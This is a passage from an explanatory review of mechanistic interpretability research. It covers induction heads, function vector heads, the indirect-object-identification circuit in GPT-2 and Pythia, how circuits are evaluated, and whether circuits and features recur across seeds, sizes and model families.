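Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a stricter test in a comment published with the 2022 study. Redwood had trained its own two-layer models without MLPs and replaced the heads' attention with idealised patterns. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating the head. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. The two-head account therefore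 leaves out about a quarter of what the induction head contributes.

In larger models, researchers usually have only the scores, which don't show how the heads are connected, so the two mechanisms above would look the same. The circuit may also have more parts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads in a large model. Ablating them made the induction heads worse at learning which token to attend to.

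The scores also don't measure what a head does on ordinary text. One head in Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85. When Olsson and colleagues gave it the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier language whose translation came next, even where the word order differed. Other induction heads are parts of larger circuits, such as the one GPT-2 small uses to choose between names.

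Many later studies score heads only on prefix matching, which can also pick out heads that do the opposite of copying. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attended to the expected token but lowered its logit. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) use prefix matching alone and acknowledge that confirming a true induction head would require checking its mechanism.

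### A sudden change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models without MLPs to the model with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer. The researchers also had a more ambitious hypothesis, that these heads perform most in-context learning. By this they meant a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it, with no change to its weights. They measured it by comparing two positions:

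token-loss difference = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Early in training, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. The final difference was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in the largest model.

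Induction heads formed during the same period of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. Olsson and colleagues call this period a phase change, and it produced a visible bump in the loss curve. Standard one-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The models' predictions, including their mistakes, changed as expected from the mechanism. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

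Timing alone could mislead, however. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. To test the link, they changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head. In a transformer, each position offers a vector called a key, which other positions' scores are based on. The modified models could mix each key with the one before it:

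new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j−1)

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With a small s, the key at "Lovelace" mostly describes "Ada", and a single head can find it. One-layer models with this change went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This supports the idea that induction is enough to produce the jump, at least in small models.

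The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads at many points in the training of the small models. In the models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues kept the attention patterns of the other heads fixed during each ablation, so induction heads still attended to the right tokens when the previous-token head was removed. The results therefore attribute to induction heads an effect that the two kinds of head produce together.

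With MLPs, the results are harder to interpret, because removing a head can also disturb the neurons that read its output. In one six-layer model, ablating a particular induction head had the opposite of the usual effect, and the researchers didn't know why. They did not run ablations on the large models, where the cost would have been much higher. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
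|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The study is good evidence that induction heads recur across model sizes. It provides less evidence about whether they recur across separately trained copies of one design, since each model was trained only once. All the models were also trained on the same data in the same order, except for some small ones trained only on books. Tom Lieberum extended the evidence to models trained by other organisations, finding heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that fit the definition.

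### Function vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean a different ability, few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model applies it to a new case. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) give the example "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", which the model should continue with "Cairo". A head that only copies cannot supply "Cairo" because the word is not in the prompt.

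Crosbie and Shutova found that some few-shot tasks depend heavily on induction heads. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Given ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced this to 59.7%, while ablating as many random heads in the same layers reduced it to 85.9%. Blocking only the induction heads' characteristic attention pattern reduced accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the damage came from losing that pattern. InternLM2-20B gave similar results.

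Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, or FV heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find FV heads for the capitals task, one first averages each head's output over many correct prompts. One then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the task, and pastes in a head's average output. The head's score is the resulting gain:

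FV score = (probability of the right answer with the average pasted in) − (probability without it)

Yin and Steinhardt calculated both scores for every head in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models were four versions of GPT-2, one Llama 2 model, and seven models from Pythia, an open family published with checkpoints from throughout training. The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads did not overlap in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

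The two scores were still correlated, and in most models the FV heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. A study that ablates the heads with the highest induction scores may therefore remove some FV heads by accident. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of FV heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads caused a large drop. The gap between induction and FV heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model ablating either type had similar effects.

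Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, which may explain part of the disagreement. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of it too. In the "Foo" and "Bar" task, the right label is always somewhere in the prompt, so a head can help by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many tasks in the collection that Yin and Steinhardt drew on require an answer that isn't in the prompt.

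The comparison also favours FV heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens, so FV heads were likely to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but can't remove it. The selection method is a weaker explanation for the trend with model size, because it was the same for every model. FV scores showed no clear trend with size.

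### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating function vector (FV) heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more, although this gap narrowed with size. Much of the conflict with the 2022 study therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

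Below 160 million parameters, neither kind of ablation affected the token-loss difference much more than ablating random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had their strongest results in small models. The difference may arise because their clearest cases were models without MLPs.

The two measures differ because ordinary text repeats itself often. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same stretch of text. A model that copies well will predict such tokens better the more text it has read, even if it learns nothing about any task.

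Şahin and colleagues then trained two models with a billion parameters each, an ordinary one and one called Hapax, whose training loss excluded those tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and Hapax 13.3%. A control model whose loss excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not explain Hapax's weaker copying. By the end of training, Hapax's accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's.

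The loss of copying did little harm to few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require the model to come up with its own answer, Hapax averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear in the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded prompts where this happened, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The token-loss difference got worse during Hapax's training. When the researchers calculated it only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden jump also disappeared from the ordinary model.

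Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector (FV) heads at around step 16,000. Many FV heads began with high induction scores and later lost them, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism.

The Hapax model developed function vector (FV) heads even though only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. FV heads can therefore develop without a sudden burst of strong induction heads, though weaker ones might still help. The main comparison used one seed, but two further seeds and a pair of larger models gave similar results.

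*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) describes other heads that copy whole words or concepts rather than individual tokens. These heads are responsible for tasks such as translating a word, and they work in parallel with ordinary induction heads. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the ordinary heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

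*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which the answer to every sum is one too high. It traces the behaviour to a circuit much like the induction circuit, except that its heads pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token. Experiments on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral showed signs of the same mechanism.

### The same heads, with different importance

Yin and Steinhardt see the growing importance of FV heads as a challenge to strong universality. However, induction heads and FV heads both recur across models, which differ in how much each kind contributes. A recent experiment separates recurrence from contribution more clearly because it holds the training data constant.

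In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third passed its input through one block of eight layers twice, so it had 28 different layers but an effective depth of 36.

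All three models had induction heads. In all three, as in Yin and Steinhardt's earlier work, ablating FV heads harmed few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did, but harmed the token-loss difference less. When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the induction heads, however, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

Prefix-matching scores would not have predicted how much the models depended on their induction heads. The grown model's strongest induction heads scored higher than the ordinary model's, and ten of the top twelve were copies of two early heads or their descendants. But the looped model's scores were close to the ordinary model's, even though the looped model depended more on its induction heads.

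*Reading Without a Reader* reports similar results for the eight small models with high induction scores. Ablating the single strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, and had a weaker but still significant effect in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not significant, which may be because backup heads compensated for the loss. Ablating the MLP in the same layer had at least as large an effect as ablating the head.

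Finding a circuit in many models does not show how important it is in any of them. A test on repeated random tokens can show that a model has induction heads, but to find out how much an ability depends on them, researchers have to ablate the heads in that model and measure that ability.

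## A name-choosing circuit followed through training and model size

Larger circuits can use induction heads for purposes other than copying. The best-studied example is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

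The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. These figures compare only the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, since other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as right only when the name beats every other token.

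A person could solve the task by listing the names (Mary, John, John), dropping any name that appears twice, and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does much the same.

### How 26 heads choose a name

Wang and colleagues found the heads involved by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching lets a changed head affect everything after it, whereas path patching holds the other heads fixed so that the change reaches only a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's attention. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three unrelated names.

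They found 26 heads, out of 144 in the model, and sorted them into seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Number | Works at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | marks where the repeated name first stood |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | copies "John" one position forward |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | marks the repetition by another route |
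| S-inhibition | 4 | last word | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | last word | "Mary" | raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last word | mostly "Mary" | lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last word | varies | replaces the name movers if they are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

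The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues pasted in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. For instance, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

where P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it points to "Mary". T is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it gives an unrelated name and −1 if it gives "Mary". Reversing only the position should therefore lower the logit difference to −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". GPT-2 small relies more on avoiding a place in the sentence than on avoiding a name, which the three-step description leaves out.

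That description also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not work out what the MLPs contribute.

### Backup heads and the three tests

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They then identified eight backup heads. Four behave much like name movers, and the rest are more varied, including one that mostly copies "John". Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

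The negative heads account for some of the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that they lower the logit of a word the model is already about to predict if that word appeared earlier in the text. With the name movers gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. The paper also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so this part of the compensation does not seem to depend on dropout.

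Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness first, they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. The logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

The second was completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should leave them performing equally well. For a set of heads K, the test measures

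gap = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. The gap was small for random sets and for whole kinds of head. But a search for the worst set found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several kinds, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing each head, after certain other heads had been removed, changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

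A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. Judged on faithfulness alone, this circuit would have been preferred to the larger one, which had twice as many heads. The completeness test exposed gaps more easily in the smaller circuit, although the search for the worst set found similarly large gaps in both.

### Prompts that repeat both names

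The three-step algorithm should fail if both names appear twice, because dropping the repeated names leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Studying the circuit had therefore helped reveal a real weakness, but the model still preferred the right name far more often than it would if it only followed the algorithm.

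Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on its own with similar prompts:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

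The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts where it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. The original circuit includes a path to the duplicate-token and induction heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary". The test averages everything outside the circuit, which removes the information that "Mary" was also repeated, so the S-inhibition heads can suppress only "John". In the full model, one of these heads splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

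A new search on the altered prompts found circuits that contained all the original heads, plus extra connections from the added words. These circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original circuit when "Mary" appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. The heads therefore carry over to the new prompts better than the three-step description does.

The circuit can also fail on prompts of the original type. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched a million random pairs of prompts for the worst failures. In each pair, the circuit ran on the first prompt, and the second supplied the activations outside the circuit. In the worst cases, the full model gave the right name, but the circuit confidently repeated the subject or took a name from the second prompt. These prompts looked harmless, and the failures persisted when both prompts had the same place and object.

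An average score is also a poor measure of how well a circuit explains the model's mistakes, because they are rare. In the 60,000 prompts of *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), GPT-2 small chose the wrong name only 640 times. A circuit that always chose the right name would match the model's choice about 99% of the time but explain none of those errors.

### The Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether such circuits persist through training and across model sizes. They found circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. They also measured the performance of two larger models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, but finding circuits in these would have taken too much computation.

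Besides IOI, they used three tasks:

- Pronouns: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", prefer "he" to "she".
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", give a number above 32.
- Verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", prefer "are" to "is".

For each model, task and checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues estimated the importance of every connection between attention heads and MLPs. They then took the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

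The parts of the circuits formed early, and at similar times in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, which matches when Yin and Steinhardt saw them in the same family. The ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time and help with that task. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Copy-suppression heads emerged over a similar period, but their speed and strength varied more.

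Larger models did not always learn faster. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time the heads take to form limits how fast a model can learn the task. The evidence for this is mainly that the timing matches. All the models also saw the same training data, which could explain why the same heads appeared after similar numbers of tokens.

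### Heads that change jobs

Some heads lost their roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost that role towards the end of training, just as another head became better at it. Performance stayed steady through these changes. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, as with GPT-2's backup heads, may explain this steadiness, but they did not test it.

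To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and then measured three of its steps at earlier checkpoints. For each step, they calculated

share explained = (effect of the heads of the expected kinds) / (effect of all heads at that step)

The researchers measured three steps: the direct effect of name movers and copy-suppression heads on the logits, the effect of S-inhibition heads on name movers, and the effect of induction and duplicate-token heads on S-inhibition heads. They did this for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the smallest because it had not learned the task.

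The shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the logits. No model's algorithm changed dramatically when its heads changed roles. Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

This is good evidence that the same general procedure recurs, although a share just above 50% leaves almost half the effect at that step unexplained. The test for the third step was also loose, because a head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average. Within one training run, the heads that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same, so comparing heads one by one would miss the similarity. This fits weak universality better than strong universality.

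### Does the circuit grow with the model?

Larger Pythia models had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components in each circuit over all checkpoints and found that this average correlated with model size at 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. They suggest that larger models spread the same role over more heads instead of making each head more specialised. But each correlation is based on only five models, so a value of 0.72 could easily arise by chance. Circuit sizes also fluctuated during training, with no clear pattern.

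A newer study gives a different impression. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced IOI circuits for individual prompts by identifying which earlier components cause each head to attend where it does. They compared their method with an older version of it:

| Model | Components, older method | Components, newer method | Connections, newer method |
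|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | 205 | 85 | 154 |
| Pythia (160 million) | 123 | 76 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 (2 billion) | 688 | 87 | 215 |

With the older method, the circuit in Google's Gemma-2 looks more than three times as large as the one in GPT-2 small. With the newer method, the two circuits have almost the same number of components, although Gemma-2's still has more connections. Part of the growth in circuit size may therefore come from methods that include more irrelevant components in larger models.

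### Negative heads that help

In GPT-2 small, the negative heads make the model worse at IOI because they lower the score of the correct name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. In the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads improve performance because they lower the score of the incorrect name, "John".

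The same rule can produce both effects. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 10 and "John" has a logit of 7 just before a copy-suppression head acts. If the head subtracts 2 from "Mary", her lead shrinks from 3 to 1. Now suppose the logits are 10 and 9. Both names are strong candidates, and the head suppresses "John", which appears more often in the prompt. Subtracting 2 from "John" increases Mary's lead from 1 to 3. Tigges and colleagues explain the Pythia result this way, since both names are already highly predicted by the time these heads act.

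A head's effect on one task is therefore a poor guide to what kind of head it is. Matching heads by whether they help or hurt on IOI would suggest that GPT-2 small and Pythia have different components, even though both have heads that affect predicted words in the same way.

Findings also differ within the GPT-2 family. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They found every kind of head that Wang and colleagues had described, but the circuit's one active negative head attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. It contributes more to the right answer than any other head. *Copy Suppression*, however, reports that two of the three heads in GPT-2 Medium that hurt IOI most are copy suppressors. The model may contain heads with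 both effects, or the studies' different methods may explain the discrepancy.

### The same heads on another task

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 Medium uses the IOI heads for another task with different wording but a similar structure. The prompt lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. As in IOI, the model has to notice a repeated word and copy one item from a short list.

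The most important 2% of heads for each task made up two sets containing 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) were in both sets. The heads that detect the repetition and those that copy the answer were largely the same for both tasks, but the middle step differed. In IOI, inhibition heads use the repetition to rule out a name, whereas on the colours task three other heads gather information from the question and direct the copying heads to the right colour. Preventing the model's final position from attending to the question reduced accuracy on the colours task from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours.

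Circuits do not always overlap in this way. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

The three inhibition heads were active on the colours task, but they gave no useful signal because they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Intervening on only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and intervening on only the negative head raised it to 78.1%. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

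The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should look, so the jump in accuracy does not mean they had found a practical repair. The change in the copying heads is more important because it suggests that inhibition and copying form a connected unit that works on colours as well as names. However, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't.

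### IOI in newer models

More recent studies have looked for the circuit in larger models and with more varied prompts. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the answer, rather than trying to match heads. The study covered three sizes of GPT-2, as well as LLaMA-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B.

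In all six models, the information passed through two places: the repeated name and the last word. The relevant directions were between a quarter and half of the way through the layers at the repeated name, and between 72% and 88% of the way through at the last word. This agrees with GPT-2 small, where induction heads mark the repeated name in the middle layers and name movers act near the end.

Keeping only these directions, 16 to 143 in total depending on the model, preserved the model's ability to choose the right name. Reversing them at either place made it choose the wrong one, and removing them at both places left it only somewhat better than chance.

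Schiffman then fitted a linear map that predicts how a change at the repeated name alters the last word. A model's own map predicted 77% of the change on average. A map from a different model predicted 60% after a conversion between the two models' activations, and none when the conversion was scrambled. This is strong evidence that information flows through the task in the same way in models from different families, but the models may still use different kinds of head, because many arrangements of heads could produce the same map.

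Within a single model, the circuit can also change with the wording. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits fall into groups according to the order of the names, while the small Pythia model's circuits depend more on other details of wording. The heads receive different signals in different groups. When the researchers tried IOI in four languages, the models reused many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Circuits for related languages were more alike.

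Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of IOI works on another, such as a version with three people instead of two. They compared 21 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In three pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 14 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in four pairs, neither did. Each model had at least one pair in which neither circuit worked on the other version. This is compatible with the reuse of heads that Nainani and colleagues found, because a circuit can have the right heads and still fail if it lacks a connection the new prompt requires.

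The task itself does not require a circuit like GPT-2's either. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained small transformers only on a symbolic version of IOI. A single layer with two specialised heads solved it perfectly by adding the heads' outputs together. The study argues that circuits in large language models may be more complicated because the same components have to serve many tasks. A model with a different architecture can also solve the task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which processes text through a running hidden state instead of attention. The model uses convolutions to shift each name one position forward, much as a previous-token head does, but performs the key operations in the hidden state of its 39th layer.

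## Comparisons across seeds, architectures, model families and kinds of input

Researchers have traced the name-choosing circuit in models that differ in size, training data and maker all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Other studies change fewer things at a time. The smallest change is a new random seed, which leaves the model's design and training text unchanged. Larger changes include a new architecture, or a model that another company trained on other data. Researchers can also keep the same model and change its input, from English to Chinese or from text to images.

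### Neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They chose such similar models to get a rough upper limit on how much models that differ more might share.

They ran the copies on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in every other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Among tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. They therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the result:

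excess correlation = (best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues averaged this difference over the other four copies and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches averaged 0.85, against 0.25 for the mixtures, would pass with 0.6. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. They acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold has no principled basis.

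The neurons that passed tended to recur in all the copies. Most had a clear meaning. Some fire on a particular letter, on the token after a comma or in medical texts. Others are easier to describe by their effects. One lowers the probability of any number between 1700 and 2050, and a few make an attention head attend to the first token of the text, which in effect switches the head off.

A share of 1–5% is strong evidence that networks don't learn the same neurons. It is weaker evidence that they don't learn the same features, because two networks could represent the same feature as a direction even if none of their neurons matched.

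### How much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders can find features of this kind, but they have random seeds of their own. Three studies trained several autoencoders on one unchanged model and counted how many features recurred, with very different results:

- Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders shared only 30% of their 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B.
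- Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. A feature from one of them reappeared in another about 75% of the time.
- *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that between 1.1% and 3.9% of features recurred.

The last study's strict matching rule, which required two features to be each other's nearest neighbours, may not explain much of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their own loose rule with one-to-one matching, they got almost the same matches. The amount of training data is another possible explanation. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference run of 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features strictly matched the reference, and with 50 million,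 29% did. The autoencoders already reconstructed the model's activations fairly well at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not mean that the features have stabilised.

Features that don't recur also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those fire less often. The unstable features from different runs lay in largely the same subspace, which suggests that the autoencoders were dividing one region of the activations in different ways.

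A comparison between models therefore needs a control in which only the autoencoder changes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) included one in *Towards Universality*, where they matched every feature in Pythia-160M to the most strongly correlated feature in a second set of autoencoders. The average correlation was 0.806 when the second set was trained on the same model, 0.725 when it was trained on a Pythia model with another seed, and below 0.2 for random features.

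The average would be 1 if every feature had a perfect match. For the second Pythia model it is 0.275 lower, and 0.194 of that gap, about 70%, appears even when the model stays the same. This is only a rough guide, because correlations aren't strictly additive, but it suggests that a new seed changes a model's features less than a direct comparison would imply.

### Five ways for a mechanism to correspond

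Matching features one by one is only one way to compare two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by several criteria because no two brains have identical wiring. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
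- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region or have a similar geometry in the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The other kinds of correspondence add confidence and show what else a researcher can expect to carry over. For example, if a kind of head always forms at the same stage of training but in varying layers, a researcher knows when to look for it in a new model but not which layer it will be in.

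Trott tested two of the five, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The models were nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head h, Trott averaged the attention from every token in a sentence to the token before it:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens, A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the one before, and the sum starts at the second token. A head that always looked one token back would score 1.

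In all four sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, though heads in the larger models formed slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in Pythia at about the same step, which makes sense because induction heads usually depend on previous-token heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that a new Pythia seed also changes the order of the training text, so the seeds' similar timing can't be due to training on the same passages at the same step. Shared text order could have explained the similar timing across Pythia sizes in the earlier study of the name-choosing circuit.

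The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their position varied even more between model sizes. This result is also less certain than the one about timing, because scoring the heads a different way changed it.

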